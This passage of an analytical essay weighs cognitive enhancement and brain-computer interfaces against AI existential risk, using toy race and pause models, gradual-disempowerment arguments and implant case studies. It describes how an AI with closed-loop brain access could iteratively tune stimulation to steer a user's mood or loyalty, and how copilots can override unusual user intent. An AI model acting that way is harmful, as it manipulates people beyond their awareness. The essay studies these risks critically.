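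They are much more confident about the order of events. Enhancement, they write, is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They expect that it would take years or decades to get a large number of enhanced researchers, so governments would first have to shut down work on the most advanced AI. People who dislike the idea of enhancement could still support the shutdown and argue about enhancement later.

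### Why extra intelligence might favour safety

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If so, raising it would speed up almost everything, including research that makes AI more dangerous. A defender of enhancement therefore needs a reason to expect that it would help safety more than it helps that research.

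In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, this principle gives reasons both for and against cognitive enhancement. One reason to slow enhancement is that it is a possible path to superintelligence. But it would also help people solve the control problem, the problem of keeping a superintelligence from acting against human interests, which is a reason to speed it up. Deciding between the two requires an estimate of which effect is larger.

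The gains in intelligence would probably have to come from new biotechnology. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, reports his view that improving cognition through better diet and public health has steeply diminishing returns.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues in detail that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would on balance lower the existential risk (X-risk) from AI. He works on amplification, and he published his reasons partly to invite counterarguments. He starts from the claim that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon must also know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. It is also easier to make nuclear material melt down than to draw steady power from it, and easier to build an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits humanity. He expects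 extra intelligence to help good outcomes more than bad ones because good outcomes need more ideas.

Persson and Savulescu start from nearly the same premise as Benson-Tilsen but reach the opposite conclusion, that greater ability would let more people cause destruction. Benson-Tilsen's inference is stronger where people can already cause destruction and need new ideas only to reach the good outcome. This is true of AI if developers could build a dangerous system just by scaling up present ones. If they also need new ideas to build one, smarter people would supply those too.

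Some problems also allow only one attempt. A developer whose AI fails to become powerful can study the failure and try again, but if the AI becomes powerful and is misaligned, nobody may survive to correct the mistake. Benson-Tilsen concludes that trial and error helps people make AI powerful, while those trying to make it safe must rely more on theory and foresight, which enhancement would improve. The argument is weaker if researchers can learn about alignment from the harmless failures of less capable systems, because alignment would then also progress by trial and error.

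Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building advanced AI. AI developers promise cures, longer lives, scientific discoveries and cheap goods. If millions of exceptionally able people were already providing these, the public would have less reason to accept the risks of AI. A richer society could also afford to monitor AI research more closely and negotiate better treaties. More speculatively, he suggests that some gifted children turn to AI after bullying or isolation, and that fewer would do so if they had more peers. He doesn't know whether this applies to 4% or 40% of them. Profit, prestige and military advantage would remain as motives, however, and a richer society would also have more money to invest in AI.

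Benson-Tilsen also argues that most leaders of AI research do not want to die, so they would stop if they understood that their work was lethal. Someone used to exponential growth can look at the first thousand cases of an epidemic and know how soon to worry. Abler researchers might similarly see that they could neither monitor nor shut down the system they were building. Benson-Tilsen admits that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete. For example, people who understand infection recoil from a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive patient, even though they cannot see the virus. Social pressure might also help, because researchers who now dismiss critics as ignorant would find that harder if many obviously abler, better-informed people agreed with the critics.

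There is some evidence against this view. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which Benson-Tilsen collects arguments against his own position, estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and remarked that almost none of them are trying to reduce existential risk from AI. Later estimates in the same discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, but the remark holds for any of these numbers. However, it doesn't show what people far above that level would do. The view also assumes that the danger is as great as Benson-Tilsen believes. If the danger is less certain, abler researchers may examine the same arguments and continue their work on AI.

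Wide access also matters to his case, because a reckless minority might use enhancement to escape the rules that everyone else supports if only a few people could have it. With enhancement available to everyone, the majority would also become better at restraining such a minority. Wide access differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a selected team, and it brings back Persson and Savulescu's problem of the malicious few, since a majority can restrain people only if it finds them in time.

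One objection is that many of the extra smart people would go into dangerous AI research. Benson-Tilsen replies that a society which steers its ablest members that way has a hard problem, and that solving it would take more intelligence. He may be right, but he could give the same reply to any objection, and it does not show that the benefits would come before the harm.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also offers a "three-line proof", which he says is not really a proof. It applies a method that Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed in *The Reversal Test* to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with much less reliable service. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. About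 60% of the first group preferred their own service, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper service that the other group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable option.

The test applies when someone judges that changing a quantity, such as average intelligence, in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, they are claiming that the present value is a local optimum, better than the values just above and just below it. Usually only a few values are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them, and the person needs to explain why it is. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

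Benson-Tilsen applies this to existential risk. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is the best one. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

His first answer is less obvious for AI than he suggests. Bostrom and Ord ask about consequences overall, and a less intelligent population would plainly be worse at medicine, science and much else. But it might also take much longer to build advanced AI, or never build it. Someone can believe that lower intelligence would reduce the risk from AI but be bad for other reasons. They aren't treating the present level of intelligence as the best one for AI risk, so the test doesn't show that their view is biased.

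Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Even if a gain of five IQ points would reduce the risk, a gain of 40 could go past the best level.

A defender of the status quo can also try to explain why the present level is a good one. One explanation Bostrom and Ord consider is that evolution has already found the best level. They reply that modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna, and that evolution favours reproduction, which is not the same as human welfare. They are more sympathetic to the argument from transition costs in the case of height. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit in return.

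*HIA and X-risk part 2* makes a similar argument about institutions. Laws, professional norms and methods of supervision have developed to suit people's present abilities, and whatever capacity society has to regulate dangerous technology depends on that fit. A fast change in those abilities could disrupt it. This explanation doesn't require a coincidence, because institutions would have adapted to whatever level of intelligence people had.

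Bostrom and Ord answer the general worry about transition costs by noting that a society bears them once, while the benefits last. They also offer a "double reversal test", in which a chemical in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add poison to the water to prevent this. If that rise is welcome, enhancement should be welcome without any poisoning, since it leads to the same result.

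This is a strong argument for a mild, gradual and universal improvement. It is weaker for a large rise in some people's intelligence, which would give institutions less time to adjust. The harms of the change might come only once, but that doesn't help if they come in the years when a single mistake with AI could be irreversible. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues more generally that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet their burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. For AI risk, the reversal test challenges the assumption that the present level of intelligence is safest, but it can't show that strong amplification would be safer.

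### How enhancement might speed up the wrong work

*HIA and X-risk part 2* examines which activities enhancement would speed up most. Benson-Tilsen does not believe all the arguments he lists there, though he says some give him "real pause". He assumes that enhancement is open to everyone, and that advanced AI would kill everyone if somebody built it before solving alignment.

He distinguishes two kinds of research that make AI more capable. "Red" research applies ideas that already work on a huge scale, with expensive data centres and a lot of publicity. "Blue" research looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. Enhancement would directly speed up blue research more, because blue research depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can detect data centres more easily than conversations between theorists.

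Red research would gain in other ways. Its high salaries and status already attract able people despite many public warnings about AI, and enhanced children would face the same incentives when they grew up. Companies could recruit enhanced people and lobby against restrictions. Companies might also speed up their work for fear that enhanced people would overtake or stop them, and governments without access to enhancement might do the same.

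Alignment research may benefit less from added talent than capabilities research does, which is the more serious problem for Yudkowsky's proposal. Benson-Tilsen points out that capabilities researchers can test many ideas and quickly see what works, whereas the most important alignment problems may appear only in systems that nobody has built. Advances in capability also combine easily, since a new training method may work with many designs and datasets. Progress in alignment often consists of learning that an approach cannot work, and newcomers must understand many such results before they can contribute, so the work is harder to divide. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and other traits that are less closely related to IQ.

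He infers that alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, while capability research also benefits from many who are only somewhat smarter. This counts against his earlier argument for wide access, because a modest improvement across the population could help capability research more than alignment, even if a small group of exceptional researchers would have helped alignment.

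Regulation might gain the least from greater intelligence. Legislators and the public need time to understand a danger, and negotiations involve a lot of routine work that cleverness does little to shorten. Most of the officials involved would also be unenhanced adults. If AI research speeds up more than regulation does, enforcement could fail suddenly. Benson-Tilsen compares this with tax evasion and media piracy, where people's ability to get round the rules can exceed the authorities' ability to enforce them.

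Enhanced people might be harder to govern in other ways. Parents, teachers and courts know how to deal with people of roughly present abilities. They may be less able to tell when someone far more intelligent is mistaken or lying, or to persuade that person that AI is dangerous. Benson-Tilsen adds that people who adopt a controversial technology may be more willing than others to break norms, and that governments that defy an international restriction on enhancement may also defy one on AI. With embryo selection, however, the parents choose, so the child would acquire their willingness to break norms only through inheritance or upbringing.

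Enhancement could also cause a bitter dispute over who should have it, which might occupy the politicians and diplomats who would otherwise be negotiating limits on AI. Unenhanced people might lose hope of influencing the future. Benson-Tilsen also worries that the first large group of enhanced people could form a close community that shares the same mistakes and seldom criticises itself, while everyone else trusts it too much. If that community wrongly decided that advanced AI was safe, it might persuade society to allow it. He hopes that a consensus of abler people would discourage AI developers, but such a consensus would be just as influential if it were wrong.

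He also lists the objection that a treatment aimed at raising IQ might make people more capable but not wiser. That depends on how closely intelligence and judgement are related.

### A race between AI and alignment

A simple race shows what enhancement would have to do. Suppose that, at present speeds, developers need 10 years to build advanced AI and researchers need 15 years to solve alignment. Both figures are invented. Enhancement multiplies the speed of AI research by a and the speed of alignment research by b, so the times become 10/a and 15/b years. Alignment comes first only if

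15/b < 10/a, which means b/a > 1.5.

Alignment research must therefore speed up by more than one and a half times as much as AI research.

| AI research speed (a) | Alignment research speed (b) | b/a | Advanced AI arrives | Alignment is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | year 10 | year 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | year 5 | year 7.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | year 5 | year 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | year 5 | year 3.75 |
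| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | year 2.5 | year 7.5 |

If enhancement doubles both speeds, AI still arrives first, and five years sooner. The gap shrinks from 5 years to 2.5, but alignment research is still only two-thirds complete when AI arrives. Benson-Tilsen makes this point when he writes that "alignment loses the race anyway". He adds that anyone who wants to use an aligned AI to end the danger must also make the advances in capability that an unaligned AI would require. Solving alignment first is not enough if somebody else then uses those advances without the solution.

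The example also shows that the measured interaction between enhancement and AI depends on the period chosen. Suppose that a catastrophe happens if, and only if, advanced AI arrives before alignment is ready. Without enhancement, AI arrives in year 10, so there is no catastrophe in the first eight years. If enhancement doubles the speed of both AI development and alignment work, the catastrophe comes in year 5, and the interaction over eight years is +100 percentage points. Over 15 years, the catastrophe happens with or without enhancement, so the interaction is zero.

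The values of a and b depend on how much of each kind of research is limited by human reasoning. Computer scientists use a formula known as Amdahl's law for similar problems. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. Suppose that enhancement makes reasoning four times faster. If reasoning takes up 90% of the time in alignment research but only 30% in AI research, where most of the time goes on building data centres and training systems, then b is about 3.1 and a is about 1.3. The ratio is 2.4, and alignment comes first. Now suppose that reasoning takes up 80% of the time in AI research but only 50% in alignment research, where progress also depends on patience and other traits that enhancement does not improve. Then a is 2.5, b is 1.6 and the ratio is 0.64, so AI comes first. These invented figures correspond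 roughly to Benson-Tilsen's two essays. They show that a claim about how much smarter people would become cannot settle the dispute without evidence about what slows each kind of research.

A delay makes the requirement stricter. If enhancement begins to affect research only after t years, 10 − t years of AI work and 15 − t years of alignment work remain, measured at the old speed. Alignment then comes first only if b/a is greater than (15 − t)/(10 − t). With a delay of five years the ratio must exceed 2, with eight it must exceed 3.5, and with ten the enhancement comes too late. The argument therefore depends on whether enhanced people could grow up in time.

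Framing the problem as a race leaves out the benefit that Yudkowsky and Soares care about most, because it assumes that researchers know when they have solved alignment. They might declare success too early, and AI developers might then rely on a solution that fails. Better-calibrated researchers could prevent this even if they worked no faster. But they would have to be able to delay the launch, because their doubts would make no difference if a competitor went ahead.

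### What an enforced pause changes

A pause changes the race because it stops one side while the other continues. Suppose that governments halt AI research for P years and alignment research carries on. Without enhancement, alignment is ready in year 15 and AI arrives in year P + 10, so the pause must last more than five years. With enhancement from the beginning, alignment comes first if

P > 15/b − 10/a.

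If enhancement doubles the speed of both AI research and alignment research, the pause needs to last only a little more than 2.5 years, half as long as without enhancement. In an open race, the same speed-up only brought failure sooner. Even if enhancement made AI research four times faster and alignment research only twice as fast, the pause would have to last more than five years, the same as without enhancement.

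Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment would take much more than 15 years to solve. Suppose it would take researchers with present abilities 200 years, while AI still needs ten years of work. A pause would then have to last more than 190 years, which no government could promise. Now suppose that enhanced researchers start work after 25 years and make both kinds of research ten times faster. The remaining 175 years of alignment work would take them 17.5 years, so alignment would be solved after 42.5 years. AI would take only one year to finish once the pause ended, so the pause would have to last more than 41.5 years. That is still extremely long, but a few generations of politicians might conceivably maintain it.

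Ending such a pause too early could be worse than having no enhancement at all. If governments lifted it in year 25, just as the enhanced researchers started work, AI would arrive in year 26 instead of year 35, with less than a fifth of the alignment work done. If chip makers kept improving computers during the pause, AI could arrive even sooner after it ended.

A pause is also unlikely to stop all AI research, since blue research is hard to detect. Suppose that the rules permanently slow AI research to a fifth of its normal speed. With the original figures and no enhancement, AI would take 50 years and alignment 15. If enhancement doubled both speeds and the rules still worked as well, AI would take 25 years and alignment 7.5, so alignment would still come first. But if enhanced researchers also found ways round the rules, so that AI research ran at four-fifths of its normal speed before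 the doubling, AI would take 6.25 years and alignment would still take 7.5. Enhancement would then have caused AI to arrive before alignment, even though the doubling applied equally to both kinds of research.

The arguments about regulation in *HIA and X-risk part 2* matter so much for Yudkowsky's plan because a pause makes enhancement much more useful, but enhancement could also weaken the pause. Selecting the first enhanced researchers and keeping them in a well-supervised institution would reduce that danger, but general access would make this control much harder. Benson-Tilsen, however, considers restricting access largely infeasible and ethically fraught, especially for embryo selection and related methods, because parents already screen embryos to reduce their children's risk of disease.

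A long pause would carry risks of its own. A participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* fears that present surveillance technology could help dictatorships spread and become permanent while the world waits. Another replies that the world has become more democratic over time, and that AI is the greater danger. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reconstructs a different reason for hesitating to slow AI, which is Bostrom's argument that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way, so an early start leaves more time to prepare. This gives little reason to oppose a pause now, because the large research effort already exists and a pause would provide time to prepare.

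## Joining brains to AI systems: a safeguard or a new kind of risk

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the most advanced AI research while people become more intelligent. Supporters of merging want people to keep pace with AI as it develops by connecting their brains to it through brain-computer interfaces. If that worked, people would keep power they might otherwise lose to machines, and enhancement would make a world with advanced AI safer. But the connection could also give an AI system, or whoever controls it, a new way to reach the user's brain.

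### From brain signals to commands, and back

When someone tries to move a hand, many neurons in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, change how often they send electrical pulses. This happens even if an injury keeps the message from reaching the muscles. An interface starts by recording these changes. In Neuralink's method, as Vance describes it in *The Merge*, a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, beside the neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids surgery by recording from sensors in a cap, but each sensor picks up a blurred mixture of signals from a very large number of neurons.

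A program called a decoder then turns the signals into a command. To train it, the user attempts or imagines a series of known movements while a computer records the activity. In a simple decoder, the speed of a cursor in one direction is a weighted sum of the activity at each electrode:

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the firing rate at the first electrode and w₁ is its weight in the decoder. Training finds the weights that bring v closest to the movements the user was attempting. If the firing rate at the first electrode rises whenever the user tries to move right, w₁ will be positive for rightward movement. Many newer decoders use neural networks, which can capture more complicated patterns. After training, the computer applies the decoder to new signals many times a second, and the user watches the cursor and corrects its path.

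The decoder's output is an estimate of what the user intends, and it covers only the kinds of intention the decoder was trained on. A cursor decoder cannot reveal what its user thinks about politics. It will also turn almost any pattern of brain activity into some movement, including activity the user did not mean as a command.

Stimulation, the reverse of recording, uses a small current or a magnetic field to make nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants use it to restore some hearing, and deep brain stimulation reduces tremor in Parkinson's disease. These methods affect many neurons at once, so they can produce a sound or change a mood much more easily than a particular thought. Nobody knows how to write a sentence or a belief into a brain. A closed-loop device combines recording and stimulation. It measures brain activity, chooses a stimulus, and measures the effect.

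### What the devices do in late 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, gave its first implant in January 2024 to Noland Arbaugh, a man paralysed from the neck down. The company says it has worked with more than 30 participants. In November, Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed the company to start a larger, pivotal trial in people with ALS, a progressive disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. A pivotal trial supplies the main evidence for a later application to sell a device. Permission for the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

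Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's performance figures, which measure control in bits per second. Ten bits per second is equivalent to choosing among 1,024 equally likely options every second. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have matched that, and one passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers. Neuralink reports no serious adverse events caused by the device. These are the company's own claims, and its best results don't show what a typical patient should expect.

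Control as good as a mouse is a large gain for a paralysed person, but not for a healthy person who can already use one. The implant therefore restores function and does not yet enhance anyone, and Silverman notes that it does not bring back movement, sensation or natural speech. The device Vance describes sends the user's intentions to a computer, and if Arbaugh consults a chatbot, its answer still appears on a screen. Vance claims more than this device does when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

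Other groups have restored different abilities. The review *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* describes a patient with tetraplegia who, after 13 weeks of training with an implant, could reach and grasp with a robotic limb that moved in seven independent ways. Systems that don't require surgery pick up blurred signals, but according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, users have still steered cursors, wheelchairs and small drones with them by imagining hand movements.

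Two newer companies openly aim beyond medicine. MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) reported that Merge Labs had raised $252 million in January, with OpenAI as its largest investor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the start-up in a personal capacity. Merge Labs announced a research programme rather than a product. It wants to connect biological and artificial intelligence to increase human capability, using interfaces that carry far more data than present ones, and it expects AI to interpret what users intend from weak or noisy signals.

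Subsense plans to read and stimulate neurons by sending charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and controlling them with magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, saw only a non-functional model of the cap. The company is still experimenting on mice and hopes to sell a medical device first and a consumer product later.

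### The argument for merging

Altman set out the idea in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He thought a merger had already begun, since phones and social media shape what people do and feel. He also thought it was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. In his view, the merger could involve electrodes or a very close friendship with a chatbot.

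Musk is more concerned with the speed of the connection. In talks since 2017 he has argued that people risk falling behind AI because they send information to computers so slowly, with their thumbs or a keyboard. Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist who has long predicted that people will outgrow their biological limits, expects tiny devices to link the brain's cortex to computers in the 2030s. He joined Subsense as an adviser in September 2026, and according to Oreskovic he said that smartphones slow people's access to AI.

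None of them needs to assume that AI will attack anyone. The best premise for their argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Workers can strike, consumers can refuse to buy, and a government funded by its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation.

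AI that does the same work better and more cheaply would remove this dependence. Companies would replace workers or lose to competitors that did. Wages would fall, leaving people with less influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss would make the others harder to resist, because companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay prosperous but no longer decide much. In the other, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider both an enormous loss and think either could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

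Joining people to AI systems could restore employers' and governments' dependence on people. If the most productive worker were a person joined to an AI system, employers would still need to hire and pay people, and governments would still have to satisfy taxpayers. Enhancement would then reduce the risk from AI (a negative interaction effect), because each joined person would weaken the process that makes AI dangerous.

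Kulveit and colleagues do not themselves propose joining brains to AI systems. Their remedies include faster democratic procedures, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and a requirement that AI output be understandable to people. Their closest proposal to merging is an AI delegate that would argue for a person's interests at machine speed, and it needs no implant. They also leave open how to tell AI that extends a person's abilities from AI that displaces the person, a question that must be answered for merging to work.

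### Whether a faster connection would help

Musk's version assumes that the slow step is getting information in and out of the head. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour, in tasks from typing to playing video games, runs at around 10 bits per second. A very good typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. If thought runs at roughly this speed, a faster connection to the brain would carry no more information, and Zheng and Meister suggest that a telephone would serve Musk about as well as implanted electrodes.

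The best Neuralink users also reach about 10 bits per second. This figure counts selections on a screen, while the earlier one counts meaningful choices in whole tasks. Still, the implant has brought some paralysed people close to the speed of a healthy hand, and it isn't clear what use a healthy person would have for a faster cursor.

Suppose someone spends ten minutes deciding what to ask an AI system and two minutes typing the request. An instant connection between brain and computer would save only the two minutes of typing. Reading the answer can take far longer. If the system produces 100,000 words of analysis in a few minutes, a person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to get through it. Sending the text into the brain faster would not help unless the person could also understand it faster.

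Kurzweil's version avoids part of this objection. He hopes that the added computers will do some of the thinking, as an extra layer of the brain, so the person would not have to read the analysis. No experiment has come close to this, but the speed of present human thought doesn't rule it out. It would raise the question of whether the person was still the one deciding.

### Who would direct a joined system

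Suppose a manager whose brain is joined to an AI system spends 30 seconds on each decision, and so makes 120 an hour. A competitor's AI makes 12,000 an hour with nobody checking them. The manager can keep up only by approving decisions in batches of a hundred, which means leaving nearly all the judgement to the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't, and their reasoning also applies to firms whose overseers have implants.

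Merging therefore helps only while the human part contributes something that AI lacks. During that period, a good interface might prolong people's influence by making their contribution larger or quicker. After that, the joined system would do just as well without the person. A similar problem appears in the economist Robin Hanson's picture of uploaded minds, which Kulveit and colleagues summarise. In that picture, competition produces a population made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Although these copies are descended from humans and fully digital, market pressure still determines how they live.

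In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar raises a related worry about Kurzweil's forecasts. If electronic parts improve exponentially while biological ones stay the same, the biological part of a joined mind will soon do a negligible share of the thinking, and its owner will be tempted to replace it. Agar argues that complete replacement is not worth the risk, because if computers cannot be conscious, the person dies, and no gain in ability makes up for that.

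Susan Schneider, also a philosopher, argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone who merged with AI might not survive, even if only part of the brain were replaced. If being the same person depends on the brain or on an unbroken stream of consciousness, at some point the changes produce somebody else, who has the original person's memories and may sincerely claim to be that person. Nobody knows where this point lies, and she advises humility about it. Her argument matters greatly to anyone considering the procedure, but Agar's point about the shrinking human share matters more for everyone else's safety, because a person who survives the merger but no longer influences the decisions is not a safeguard.

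Altman's idea of "one team" also assumes that the AI shares the person's goals. Connecting a misaligned system to a brain would not align it. The connection might give researchers better information about what people want, but they would still have to make the system act on it. So merging cannot replace alignment and would probably have to come after it. Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres reject the goal of merging, whatever its chances of success.

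### The claim that convergence is a class of its own

Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher and neuroscientist, thinks that technologies like these create a new category of danger when they are combined. He calls it "civilizational frontier risks" in *Homo HURAQUS 2050 and the Disruptive Techno-Convergence Era*, a 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA. These are systemic, cross-border and potentially existential problems that arise when powerful technologies meet the basic human drives for power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency. "Homo HURAQUS" is his name for a hybrid of humanoid robotics, AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology that might rival humans around 2050. In an earlier version, *Homo HURAQUS 2050*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in 2025, he says more directly that convergence makes each of these risks worse, so they are not isolated.

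One of his examples supports this. AI reduces the expertise needed to alter genetic material, so people who could not engineer a disease with AI or synthetic biology alone could do so with both. That interaction is plausible, but it is between AI and biotechnology and involves no enhanced person. Most of his other examples concern one technology at a time, such as quantum computers that break encryption. The danger he names from genetic editing, cognitive augmentation and neural interfaces is a society divided into enhanced and unenhanced people, which could happen without advanced AI.

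His definition is also too broad to mark out a separate class of risk. He says that these risks appear when technological power outpaces ethics, politics and governance. That gap is a real problem, but a single technology can create it, as nuclear weapons did in 1945. Whether brain interfaces and AI together create a new kind of risk depends on how particular harms would come about.

### An AI decoder that shares control

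Every modern interface uses a trained decoder, but some now add a second AI system that infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. In 2025, Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested such a "copilot" with four people, three without impairments and one paralysed from the waist down (UCLA Samueli Newsroom, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). Each wore an EEG cap, and a decoder turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. The copilot inferred what the participant was trying to do from the decoded movements and a camera view of the scene.

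In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the robotic arm to move four blocks to marked positions. All four participants finished both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. His cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot, according to the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Fernández, who was not involved in the study, called it a preliminary proof of concept. It had one patient, no control group and no randomisation, and the tasks did not imitate daily life.

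For this man the AI added to his control, since without it he could not move the blocks at all. The hazard appears when someone wants something unusual. Suppose that a user at a table has reached for the cup 95 times out of 100 and for the bottle 5 times. Today the brain signal favours the bottle by four to one. A copilot that combines both pieces of evidence in the standard way multiplies the odds:

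4 × (5/95) ≈ 0.21, or about a 17% chance that the user wants the bottle.

The copilot will therefore help the arm towards the cup. It would switch to the bottle only if the signal favoured the bottle by more than 19 to one. The weaker the signal, the more the action depends on the system's prediction of what the user wants, and a paralysed person may have no quick way to object except through that same signal.

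Designers can choose how much control to give the machine. Some systems wait for one mental signal and then complete the whole movement, while others combine the user's commands with the machine's throughout. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can perform better than direct brain control, but users prefer to keep more control. That preference gives developers a reason to leave the user in charge, although competition could weaken that reason if the more automatic device is also much faster. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one researcher expects more general AI models to help future copilots infer intentions and adapt in real time.

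Phones already have a mild form of this problem when they "correct" an unusual word to a common one. The user can see the mistake and retype the word, because fingers and eyes work independently of the software. With a brain interface, the same software may interpret both the original command and the attempt to cancel it. The mechanism is partly new, but the likely harms are accidents and disputes about responsibility, which would add almost nothing to existential risk. The problem could also escape regulation if nobody had to review later changes to the copilot.

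### Influence that bypasses deliberation

A device that stimulates the brain could change what people want as well as what they do. Doctors have reported unintended effects in some patients after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, including new impulsiveness and unusually high mood. An AI system with access to a closed-loop device could seek such effects deliberately. It would vary the stimulus slightly, record how the user's brain and behaviour responded, keep the changes that moved the user towards a goal, and repeat this thousands of times. The goal might be calm, concentration, more time spent on a service, or loyalty to a leader.

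Social media companies already run a similar cycle when they show people posts, measure the reaction and choose the next posts accordingly. Chatbots can also change people's opinions through conversation. A person can notice a post or an argument, doubt it and discuss it with a friend, but stimulation gives the user nothing to examine. The resulting mood would feel like the user's own, and people readily invent reasons for moods whose cause they don't know.

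Of the hazards of joining brains to AI, this is the clearest candidate for a distinct mechanism, because it needs both the implant and a system that can steer it. But simpler software could carry out a crude version of the search, so advanced AI isn't strictly necessary, though it makes the mechanism far more effective.

For now, Neuralink's implant reads signals, and Subsense's two-way system exists only as a plan and some animal experiments. To threaten humanity's future, such influence would have to reach either a large share of the population or a few people with exceptional power. Heads of government have good reason to refuse a device that an outsider can adjust. An entire population might gradually accept one if it made work easier and everybody else had it, as happened with smartphones. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar argument that competition forces states to adopt whatever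 is effective, whether or not it is good for people.

### Attacks on implants

Any device that communicates wirelessly and accepts new software gives attackers a possible way in. An intruder might steal recordings from a brain implant, disable it or change how it behaves. Changing its behaviour matters most when the implant stimulates the brain, because this could alter the user's own judgement.

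AI makes such attacks more worrying by reducing the skill they require. The effect can be a true interaction even though each part is familiar. Suppose that a million people have implants, and that each faces a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful attack per year. If advanced AI made attacks ten times as likely, the expected number of victims would rise from one a year to ten. Without implants there would be no victims of this kind, with or without AI. The interaction is then

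10 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 9 victims a year.

The combination causes nearly all of the harm, but it harms only nine people. A catastrophe would require a large part of the population to have implants and a single flaw that let an attacker reach most of them at once. Manufacturers can limit that risk by keeping essential functions off the network and giving users a physical off switch.

Phones, cars, pacemakers and medical databases already carry the same general risk. Al-Rodhan warns that quantum computers could expose health, genetic and biometric records, which whoever holds them could use to coerce people, even those without implants. Brain recordings would add to the data that could be stolen and make the consequences worse for the victim, but the method would still be ordinary hacking.

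### Monitoring that could entrench a regime

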